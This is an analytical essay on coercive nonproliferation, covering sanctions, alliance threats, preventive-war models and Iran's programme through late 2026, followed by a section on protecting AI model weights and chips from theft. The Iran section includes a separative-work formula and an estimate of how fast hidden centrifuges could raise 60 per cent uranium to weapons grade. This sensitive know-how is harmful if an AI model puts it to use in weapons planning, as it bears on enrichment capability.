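Sanctions have a poor record against nuclear programmes that are already under way. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that they work mostly by deterring countries from starting programmes, which this record leaves out. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against new nuclear programmes much more certain. After that, Miller says, few countries that depended heavily on the United States started programmes. The governments that did start them were isolated and had little to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped them.

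This effect could be large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 governments want a bomb and fear of sanctions keeps 12 of them from starting. The other eight go ahead and face sanctions, which stop one of them. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives a success rate of one in eight, or about 13 per cent, even though the policy stopped 13 of the 20 governments, or 65 per cent.

Miller tested his argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and on the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. American protection could also explain his results, since countries dependent on the United States often have it and so have less need of a bomb. His comparison of the years before and after the laws helps address this, because many of those countries had American protection in both periods. But it does not separate the effect of sanctions from that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or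 the suppliers' export lists, which arrived in the same decade. He is probably right that sanctions deter more programmes than they stop, but how much of the deterrence is due to sanctions alone remains unclear.

### Threatening to abandon an ally

A government can also threaten to stop protecting an ally that builds a bomb. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), a detailed history of West Germany, argues that American protection alone does not keep an ally from wanting nuclear weapons, because the ally may doubt that the protection will last. In his account, West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions in the 1960s because the United States made military protection depend on its doing so.

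Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, puts more weight on reassurance. He found that American officials who publicly promised stronger conventional defences in Europe were privately trying to bring troops home. He concludes that they promoted the strategy partly to make West Germans feel safe enough to do without nuclear weapons of their own. The two accounts fit together fairly well, because the United States could use the threat of withdrawing protection as leverage only after it had convinced the West Germans that the protection was real.

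Gerzhoy's evidence comes from one country, but the same method worked in South Korea. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two divisions there, and President Park Chung Hee soon began a secret weapons programme. He arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials warned him that going ahead would endanger the alliance and American help with nuclear power, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

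The United States had to press Taiwan twice to stop its nuclear weapons work. Taiwan began work on a bomb after China's test in 1964. In 1976, under American pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised not to extract plutonium, but secret work went on in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States with evidence of this work, and Washington made Taiwan shut down its research reactor. The pressure worked, but the United States needed a spy to show that Taiwan had not kept its first promise.

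Threatening to abandon an ally takes fewer resources than bombing a rival, and nobody died in these cases. But carrying out the threat would increase the ally's need for a bomb. The method also works only on countries that depend on the one making the threat, so the United States could never have used it on the Soviet Union. Gavin writes that American efforts to stop France's programme earned only mistrust and enmity.

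### When a threat of war deters a programme

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) used a mathematical model to work out when the threat of preventive war keeps a rival from arming. The simplest version has a leading state and a rival, and runs over two periods.

1. The rival secretly decides whether to pay for a weapons programme.
2. If it does, the leading state may or may not get clear evidence of it in time.
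3. The leading state then either attacks or offers the rival a share of whatever they are disputing. An attack ends the programme but is costly.
4. If there is no attack and the rival has paid for a programme, it has a bomb in the second period and can demand a larger share.

Let *L* be what the leading state expects to lose if the rival gets a bomb, which in this model is also what the rival gains. Let *C* be the total cost of a preventive war, *k* the cost of the programme, and *p* the chance that the leading state finds out in time. The threat of war is credible only if

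*L* > *C*,

because otherwise the leading state would rather live with the bomb than fight. A credible threat deters the rival only if

(1 − *p*) × *L* ≤ *k*.

The left-hand side is the rival's gain from a bomb multiplied by the chance that its programme goes unnoticed. If this product does not exceed the programme's cost, the rival has no reason to start. The examples below use invented numbers.

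| | *L* | *C* | *k* | *p* | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good intelligence | 30 | 20 | 6 | 0.9 | No programme, because the expected gain is 3 and the cost is 6 |
| Poor intelligence | 30 | 20 | 6 | 0.5 | The threat fails to deter, because the expected gain is 15 |
| Expensive war | 30 | 40 | 6 | 0.9 | The rival builds a bomb, because nobody will attack it |

With these values of *L* and *k*, a credible threat deters only if the leading state has at least an 80 per cent chance of finding out in time. American intelligence on the Soviet programme was nowhere near that good.

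The case with poor intelligence is the most dangerous. If the rival never armed, the leading state would have no reason to attack, so the rival could arm safely. If the rival always armed, the leading state would always attack, and arming would waste money. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable. Under Debs and Monteiro's formulas, the rival arms 80 per cent of the time, and the leading state attacks 60 per cent of the time even when it has seen no sign of arming. War breaks out in 76 per cent of cases, and about one war in six is against a rival that had no programme.

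These percentages are only as reliable as the invented numbers behind them, but wars of this kind do happen. Debs and Monteiro apply their model to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which turned out to have no active nuclear programme. *Additional Cases*, an appendix to Avey's book, helps to show how unusual that war was. Of the sixteen wars Avey counts between nuclear and non-nuclear states, including Suez, the Falklands and Kosovo, only the invasion of Iraq was publicly justified mainly as a way to end suspected weapons programmes.

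The model also gives the rival unusually little to lose from war. The leading state never offers the rival more than it would get by fighting, so a rival that is caught loses only the money it spent. Real rulers can lose their lives or their country, so a smaller chance of being caught might deter them. But clear evidence is never wrong in the model, whereas real analysts can be confident and wrong, as they were about China's plant at Baotou.

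In a longer version of the model, an attack keeps the rival from starting again for a limited time. If the rival will resume as soon as it can, attacking is worthwhile only if the losses avoided during the delay exceed the losses from the war. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leading state would lose 4 a year from a rival's bomb and 20 from a war, and that each later year counts for 5 per cent less than the one before. Five years without the bomb are then worth 18.1, which is too little to justify the war, while six are worth 21.2, which is just enough. A government that overestimates the delay by one year could therefore start a war that isn't worth fighting even by its own criteria.

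### When to attack and when to wait

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model when a state would attack a rival's nuclear programme in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, the programme takes an unpredictable time to succeed, and the leading state has only imperfect information about its progress. Each period, the leading state revises its estimate using new intelligence, then decides whether to attack or wait. Early on, waiting makes sense because the programme may fail by itself and there may still be time to attack later. War becomes attractive once the leading state thinks a bomb is probably close.

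A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose a bomb would cost the leading state 30 in today's terms and a war would cost 20, and that putting the war off for a year makes it 5 per cent cheaper in today's terms. Let *h* be the chance that the rival gets a bomb in the coming year. Attacking now costs 20. Waiting a year and then attacking, if there is still no bomb, has an expected cost of

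30*h* + 0.95 × 20 × (1 − *h*).

Waiting is better than attacking as long as *h* is below about 9 per cent. The leading state should therefore wait if its intelligence officers estimate *h* at 5 per cent and attack at once if they estimate it at 15 per cent, but few intelligence services could reliably tell which of those two figures is right.

The calculation assumes that an attack next year would work as well as one today. If the rival is moving its plants underground, a later attack is less likely to work, so the leading state should act on weaker evidence. This makes mistaken wars more likely, and it gives a rival a strong incentive to reveal anything it is hiding for innocent reasons.

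### Programmes that never started

If a threat of war stops a government from ever starting a nuclear weapons programme, there is no programme or attack to count. Lists of attacks therefore leave out what might be the greatest success of coercion. They also leave out governments that never wanted a bomb, which outsiders cannot distinguish from those that were deterred.

In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) use the histories of sixteen countries to try to tell these groups apart. They argue that to get the bomb, a country needs both a serious threat that no ally will deal with and enough strength or protection to keep its enemies from attacking before the bomb is ready. According to the publisher's summary, weak and unprotected countries "cannot get" nuclear weapons. If this is right, the threat of attack has stopped more programmes than attacks have.

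But when a country has not built a bomb, that is not always evidence for this, because some leaders did not want one and did not have to be deterred. The book opens with a remark by an admiral who ran Brazil's navy from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a programme. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, date Argentina's from 1968 to 1990, yet they find no enemy it was aimed at and accept that Argentina probably wasn't trying to build a bomb. Their rules for identifying allies are clear but can give odd results. They count the United States as Morocco's informal ally in 1993, when Algeria ended its programme, because of a crisis in 1975 and 1976. But fixed rules stop researchers from deciding which states had protection after seeing which ones got the bomb.

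Gavin doubts that theory can settle such questions. He is wary of confident explanations for events that never happened, because historians have read millions of pages about the First World War and still disagree about its causes. He grants that costly American policies may have prevented a nuclear disaster, but thinks this is very hard to prove or disprove. This difficulty is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of how many nuclear programmes fear has prevented, but a weaker one for assuming that it prevented none, since South Korea's leaders gave up a plutonium plant under a documented threat.

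### The odds of a long monopoly

Even a policy that works well in any one year may not keep a monopoly for long. Suppose each of *n* rivals has the same chance *h* of getting a bomb in a given year. The monopoly survives the year only if all of them fail, so it lasts *T* years with probability

(1 − *h*)^(*nT*).

| Yearly chance for each rival | Monopoly lasts ten years against one rival | Monopoly lasts ten years against three rivals |
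|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 21% |

To have an even chance of keeping a monopoly for ten years against three rivals, the leading state would have to keep each rival's chance of acquiring the technology to about 2.3 per cent a year.

The formula assumes that rivals' chances of success are independent and that *h* stays the same every year, but neither is quite true. A new programme has almost no chance of success in its first year and a much better one once its reactor is running. Rivals also learn from the same sources, as Khan's customers did, and face the same export controls. They therefore tend to succeed or fail together, which makes a long monopoly likelier than the formula suggests. With three rivals, each with an *h* of 0.1, the true chance of a ten-year monopoly would be above the formula's 4 per cent, but no higher than the 35 per cent for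 a single rival.

The same arithmetic can compare denial with bombing. Against one rival, export controls that cut the yearly chance of a bomb from 0.2 to 0.1 raise the odds of a ten-year monopoly from 11 to 35 per cent, provided the controls work for the whole ten years. Now suppose the leading state bombs a rival whose yearly chance is already 0.1, and the attack rules out a bomb for four years. If the rival then carries on as before, the odds rise from 35 to 53 per cent. But if the attack makes the rival try harder and its yearly chance afterwards is 0.2, the odds fall to 26 per cent. The break-even point is a yearly chance of about 0.16, so the attack lowers the odds of keeping the monopoly if it raises the rival's later yearly chance by more than about 60 per cent.

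## Sabotage and bombing in Iran, 2007 to 2026

Iran is the best case for judging whether attacks make a rival try harder. Since about 2007 the United States and Israel have used computer sabotage, assassination, sanctions, bombing and finally war against Iran's nuclear programme. The United States also tried limiting the programme by agreement. By December 2026 Iran had no known bomb, and nobody outside the country could say where its enriched uranium was.

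### Stuxnet

Most of the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, were IR-1s, a fragile model based on designs Iran bought from Khan's network. Around 2007, American and Israeli intelligence services began to break them with malicious software, which security companies later named Stuxnet. Neither government has formally admitted this, but American officials described the operation to David Sanger of the New York Times in 2012.

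Natanz had no connection to the internet, so the software had to travel on memory sticks and contractors' laptops. It searched for the Siemens controllers that ran the centrifuges and did no damage elsewhere. An early version closed valves so that gas pressure built up inside the machines. A later one, released in 2009, sped the rotors up from 1,064 turns a second to 1,410, near the limit of what they could withstand, for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop for fifty minutes. Meanwhile, the operators in the control room saw recordings of normal readings, so they had reason to blame bad parts or each other.

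The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted 4,920 centrifuges enriching uranium in May 2009 and 3,772 in January 2010. Production of low-enriched uranium gas still rose from roughly 85 kilograms a month in the autumn of 2009 to about 120 in 2010, apparently because the remaining centrifuges worked better.

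Obama administration officials told Sanger that Stuxnet had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that Iran's capacity had grown during the supposed attack and that the sabotage may even have helped Iran by exposing weak points.

A rough calculation supports the sceptics. In the spring of 2010 about 3,900 centrifuges were making 120 kilograms a month. If 4,900 had worked equally well, they would have made about 150. Iran therefore lost about 360 kilograms, or three months' production, over a year without the broken centrifuges. Stuxnet could have caused a two-year delay only if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster. That is possible, because thousands of installed centrifuges stood idle, but they may have been idle for other reasons. Security researchers found Stuxnet in June 2010, and after that Iran could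 clean its controllers and check for the next attack.

### Killing scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists and engineers with bombs or guns. Most observers blamed Israel, which neither confirmed nor denied involvement. In November 2010, one bomb killed Majid Shahriari, a nuclear physicist, and another the same morning wounded his colleague Fereydoon Abbasi, who became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation three months later.

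Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how long these killings delayed Iran's programme. They probably delayed it less than they would have delayed a young programme. Iran had been enriching uranium since 2006, and by 2010 hundreds of people had the tacit knowledge that only a few had at the start. The killings may have frightened graduates away from the work, but that would be hard to measure, and Iran kept adding centrifuges until it agreed to limit them.

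### The 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

| Subject | Iran's undertaking | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | No more than 300 kg of uranium gas, enriched to at most 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
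| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060, all IR-1s, at Natanz | 10 years |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Centrifuge production | IAEA surveillance | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA surveillance | 25 years |

Inspectors could also ask to see undeclared sites, and a commission could settle any dispute over access within 24 days. Iran shipped some eleven tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete. In its resolution endorsing the agreement, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the Security Council said that full implementation would help build confidence that the programme was peaceful.

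American officials estimated that under the limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. If Iran had tried, inspectors would have seen it begin. Surveillance of centrifuge production mattered most for detection, because a secret plant would have needed a supply of centrifuges.

Critics objected that the main limits would expire, after which Iran could expand its nuclear program with the world's approval, and that Iran could spend its new income on missiles and allied militias. Both objections were fair, but the agreement ended because President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. Iran stayed within them for another year and then began to exceed them in steps.

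The agreement also came about partly through coercion. Sanctions had helped persuade Iran to negotiate, and fear of an Israeli attack had helped persuade the other governments.

### From 3.67 to 60 per cent

In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's weapons research before 2003. Within a week Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20 per cent and an end to the extra inspections unless sanctions were lifted. A draft already existed, so the killing probably hastened the law rather than caused it. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol, which had let inspectors visit undeclared sites. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges.

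That April an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and within days Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 per cent. In June saboteurs struck a centrifuge workshop at Karaj and wrecked some of the IAEA's cameras there, and Iran removed the rest. By September, according to Crisis Group, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi was warning his board that Iran's failure to give access to monitoring equipment was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to track the programme.

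Diplomatic pressure had a similar result. After the IAEA's board censured Iran in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, as the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* records. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the treaty that obliges it to account for its nuclear material. The same day Iran told the agency that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan.

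### Twelve days in June 2025

The inspectors planned to visit the new plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the visit never took place, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Israel's campaign lasted until 24 June. On 22 June the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan with missiles and with bombs designed to reach deep bunkers. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material: the enrichment plant at Fordow, two more at Natanz, and four plants at Isfahan that processed uranium or made fuel. The attacks also damaged the unfinished reactor and a heavy-water plant near Arak. Thirteen other declared facilities were not damaged. Israel also killed more than a dozen scientists, including Abbasi.

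Officials disagreed at once about the damage. MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) reports that Trump claimed the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme, while the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, initially estimated a delay of a few months. A later American assessment suggested a somewhat longer delay. According to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), it estimated that Iran would have needed three to six months to build a bomb before the war and would need nine to twelve months after it.

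| Source of the estimate | Date | Delay caused by the strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | June 2025 | A few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | Many years |
| Pentagon spokesman | July 2025 | One to two years |
| American intelligence, later assessment | Summer 2025 | About six months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. "Many years" is a defensible estimate of how long Iran needs to rebuild an industry that can enrich uranium by the tonne. The shorter estimates are for a single bomb made from uranium that Iran already has, which requires a much smaller plant, and they assume that Iran starts at once. By December 2026 almost eighteen months had passed without any known attempt. On the American figures, the physical damage cannot explain a delay that long. Either Iran chose not to start, or it feared another attack,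 or it was working in secret.

Most of the uranium survived. Grossi told a Swiss newspaper in October 2025 that most of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was still at Isfahan and Fordow, with some at Natanz, according to Israel National News' *IAEA: Iran has not resumed enrichment*.

### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian envoys held indirect talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, as Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports. Trump said he had to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. But his Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told a congressional committee in writing that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had not tried to rebuild it. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) quotes her testimony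 and reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave other reasons for the attack, including Iran's growing stock of missiles and drones.

The new attacks did little further damage to the nuclear programme. Satellite pictures showed damaged entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to the heavy-water plant, and a wrecked structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station. After two months of war, American intelligence's estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed since the summer of 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. Iran meanwhile struck Dimona, where Israel has a nuclear facility, and Iranian state television called the strike retaliation for an attack on Natanz. Data centres in the Gulf were also damaged.

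The heaviest fighting ended in April, but talks stalled. In June the United States launched new airstrikes and Iran fired at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to the Associated Press's *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026). A week later, on 17 June, Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum. Under it, a final agreement would settle what happened to the enriched uranium, including by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. This sequence comes from *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and Security Council* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's version of the IAEA's November report.

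The war was still unresolved on 4 December, when CBS News published its *Live Updates*. An American blockade had turned back 163 ships, and Iran said the Strait of Hormuz would stay shut until the United States met seven conditions. Oil cost over 30 per cent more than before the war. Trump no longer thought he needed a deal, and said that new Israeli strikes "would certainly make sense" once Israel had a new government.

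### What inspectors can no longer check

Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency stopped inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation. An agreement in Cairo that September let inspectors back into some undamaged sites, but Iran cancelled it in November after the IAEA's board demanded full compliance. By then European governments had triggered the return of UN sanctions. By late 2026 inspectors could visit only Bushehr.

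The missing material is the stock that the IAEA estimates Iran held as uranium gas on 13 June 2025.

| Enrichment | Uranium |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 per cent | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5 per cent | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20 per cent | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg |

In November 2026 the agency could not verify the 440.9 kilograms in the last row or the 8,599.6 kilograms in the other three rows. Including uranium in other forms, the total was 9,874.9 kilograms, almost 49 times the 2015 limit, equivalent to 202.8 kilograms of uranium.

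The 60 per cent material matters most because Iran has already done nearly all the work of making it usable in a bomb. Engineers measure that work in separative work units. For *P* kilograms of product, *T* of waste and *F* of feed, it is

*P·V*(*x*ₚ) + *T·V*(*x*ₜ) − *F·V*(*x*f), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))

and each *x* is the share of uranium-235. Making one kilogram at 90 per cent from 60 per cent feed, with waste at 20 per cent, takes 1.75 kilograms of feed and about 2.2 units of work. Starting from natural uranium, it takes about 190.

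The IAEA's working figure for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Producing that would take some 49 kilograms of Iran's 60 per cent stock and 62 units of enrichment work. If Iran has hidden 170 of its better centrifuges, and each does five units a year, they could finish in about four weeks. The whole stock would supply nine bombs. Grossi has put the number at up to ten, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Building the weapon would take longer than enriching the uranium, because Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal and Israel bombed the conversion plant at Isfahan.

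Nobody outside Iran knows whether it has those 170 machines. The IAEA lost track of centrifuge production in 2021. It also does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is, which Iran did not declare until 2025, or whether the plant holds nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believe the plant is in a tunnel complex that the United States and Israel bombed. In February 2026, before the war, satellite images showed vehicles going regularly to the entrance of the tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium.

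Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October 2026 that since June 2025 "we have not identified any activity to repair or reconstruct" the damaged facilities. This is useful evidence that Iran has not restarted its old industry, which would be hard to hide from satellites, but it is little evidence about whether Iran has a small underground plant. After the Osirak reactor was bombed, Iraq left the ruins alone and worked elsewhere.

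In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security reported unusually fast construction at a fortified underground site in a mountain midway between Isfahan and Natanz. The institute thought the site might be for missiles or other weapons but could not rule out a nuclear purpose, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *American Institute Spots a Fortified Underground Iranian Facility* (2026). The institute's earlier *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) named another complex, Pickaxe Mountain near Natanz, as a place where Iran might rebuild its centrifuge programme.

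The bombing has thus made its own results hard to check. Photographs can show a crater, but someone has to enter the site to learn whether the uranium and spare centrifuges were underneath. Inspectors also used to provide warning, and by Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, losing it weakens the next threat and makes a mistaken war more likely.

Iran and its opponents blame each other for the loss. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, told the IAEA's board that the "loss of continuity has a cause", meaning the attacks, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. In November Iran ruled out normal inspections while the United States kept threatening it. The European Union answers that only Iran's refusal keeps inspectors out, since there is no technical obstacle.

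Both are partly right. Iran had been restricting inspectors for four years before the bombing, and being attacked does not end its treaty obligations. But its fear that inspections help its enemies choose targets has some basis. Attacks followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026, and the American government now offers $20 million for information on the programme. A government in that position may refuse inspectors because it is building a bomb or because it does not want its remaining sites bombed, and outsiders cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

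### Whether force has kept Iran from a bomb

The first argument for force is that Iran has had the basic technology for about twenty years and still has no known weapon, while Pakistan took about ten years to go from stolen designs to enough uranium for a bomb. Iran also enriched uranium only to 60 per cent, although reaching 90 would have taken little more work. A government might do this if it expected the last step to bring an attack. Nobody detected any enrichment in the year and a half after June 2025. If Iran had continued at its early 2025 pace, it would have had far more uranium at 60 per cent by the end of that period than the 440.9 kilograms now missing.

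Iranian policy explains part of this record, however. The IAEA and Western governments think Iran ended its organised weapons programme in 2003, before Stuxnet and long before any bombing of Natanz. Fear of the United States, which had just invaded Iraq, may have contributed, as may the exposure of Iran's secret sites and the hope of a deal. From 2016 to 2019 the 2015 agreement held Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, with inspectors present. Iran showed the most restraint when sanctions were lightest, which is evidence against crediting force for that restraint.

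Those who think force strengthened Iran's motive to seek nuclear weapons note that it often responded to attacks by advancing its nuclear programme. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent within days of the explosion at Natanz. Mohammad Eslami, the head of the nuclear programme, says Iran built its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Khamenei, whom the attackers killed on the first day of the 2026 war, had publicly declared that Islam forbids nuclear weapons. His successors may take a different view after two wars in nine months, and after seeing that no one bombs North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.

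That argument is plausible but not proven. Iran began to exceed the 2015 limits because of sanctions, before Fakhrizadeh was killed, and a government with something to hide could also give Eslami's explanation. No published intelligence shows that Iran has decided to build a bomb. Iran has also stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still admits inspectors to Bushehr. A government racing to build a weapon might not bother to do either, though Saddam Hussein used treaty membership as cover.

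Force has probably delayed an Iranian bomb by at least the six months the United States estimated, and perhaps by much more if fear of another attack has kept Iran from starting to build one. But it has not dealt with the uranium. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, called giving up the uranium a "red line". Diluting it inside Iran, as the June memorandum proposed, would not necessarily cross that line, but inspectors would first have had to find and weigh it.

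## Guarding AI models and chips, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep its lead in AI by denying China advanced chips, while American companies have tried to guard their models. Inspectors could account for Iran's uranium by finding and weighing it, but a stolen model is harder to trace because it is a computer file and the owner still has the original after a thief copies it.

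America's lead over China in AI is short. In 2026 China's best models scored about as well across dozens of tests as American models had six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also publishes on AI risks. The charity wants the United States to slow down, so it has a reason to stress how much China depends on American help. But David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, gave a similar estimate of six to nine months while arguing that America had to race.

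### What a rival needs

To build an advanced model, a company needs good methods, people who know how to use them, data, and processing power (compute), mostly from specialised chips. Training uses these to set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

| What AI requires | Nearest nuclear counterpart | How a rival might get it |
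|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, the methods for building and training a model | Bomb designs | Published papers, spies, its own research |
| Tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running | The plant engineers' experience | Hiring people who have it |
| Training data | No close counterpart | The internet, paid experts, another model's answers |
| Compute | Uranium and the plants that process it | Buying, smuggling, renting, making its own chips |
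| Model weights | Finished bombs | Copying a file |

Tacit knowledge is as hard to steal as it was in 1944. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, on the "taste" for good problems that students acquire by watching how their supervisors react to ideas. A spy can't copy that taste from documents, but China may not need to steal it, because more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and a growing share of them stay there to work.

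### Why stolen weights resemble a finished bomb

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared the theft of an advanced model's weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. That comparison is more accurate than one with stolen designs. Soviet designers learned what to build from Fuchs's papers, but the Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium, which took until 1949. Training a model is the equivalent work, and a thief who copies the weights can skip it.

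A stolen model still needs chips to run, so a thief with few chips can run few copies. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If both countries devoted the same share of their computing power to running the same model, China could run about a sixteenth as many copies. That might be enough to search an enemy's software for weaknesses, but it would be a serious handicap in research or in selling the model to millions of users.

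Stolen weights also go out of date as their owner trains better models. To keep up, the thief needs compute, data and the owner's methods. Aschenbrenner thought stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, would have done little for China without those methods. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research, since China could use it to work out the methods it lacked. Even then, China would have to test the resulting ideas on its own smaller stock of chips.

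### Whether scale makes spying matter less

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying will matter less if progress in AI comes mainly from scale. According to the scaling hypothesis, existing methods can produce extremely powerful AI once companies make their models large enough. A rival would then be held back by a lack of hardware and money, and no stolen idea would help it as much as the implosion design helped Soviet scientists.

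The argument holds for ideas but not for weights. Suppose the leader trains a model in one month, and a rival knows the same methods but has a sixteenth of the compute. The rival would need sixteen months to train an equal model. Stealing the leader's research notes would save it almost no time, but stealing the weights would save it all sixteen months. The more a model's performance depends on scale, the more a rival gains by stealing its weights.

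Aschenbrenner thought ideas were worth stealing too. He estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, and that secret methods could become worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He expected American companies to be years ahead of Chinese ones if they kept those secrets. They are about half a year ahead, which could mean that their secrets leaked or that Chinese researchers found equally good methods. Chinese researchers probably invented at least some of their methods, since DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, became famous in January 2025 for getting strong results from few chips.

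*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also acknowledges that spies could pass on useful knowledge about preparing data or assembling large amounts of computing power, even if scale matters most. The one well-documented theft of recent years involved this kind of knowledge.

### How well companies guard their secrets

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of the company's AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with two companies in China, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. In 2023 he founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which developed software to help train AI models. The American government says he told investors his company could reproduce Google's computing infrastructure. He took about a fifth as many pages as all the known atomic spies took together and, as far as the charges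 show, acted alone.

The former Google engineer received a light sentence. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026, but a judge dismissed the espionage counts and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, according to Associated Press' *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies that an American criminal court could hardly have reached. One of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies ever investing in Zhisuan.

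The security of model weights is usually measured on a five-level scale that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024. A company at level one can stop amateurs, at level two professional hackers looking for easy targets, and at level three criminal gangs and dishonest employees. At level four it can stop most routine operations by the most capable intelligence services, and at level five most of their top-priority operations.

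In 2024 no leading company was near the top of such a scale. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published a similar scale from 0 to 4, and Aschenbrenner reported that the laboratory rated itself 0. He also cited an unnamed security expert who thought that even if companies rushed to improve their security, China could probably still steal the weights of a very advanced model if it made the theft its first priority. When the AI company Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most non-state thieves, but said the new standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

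Reuters reported in the autumn of 2026 that few thefts of model weights are known. This is only mildly reassuring, because some thefts may not have been detected or disclosed. The army thought in 1944 that it had prevented any serious loss, but it learned of Hall's spying six years later. A company that discovers a theft also has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Attempts seem to be growing. Google's threat analysts said in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly going after AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

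### Copying a model through its answers

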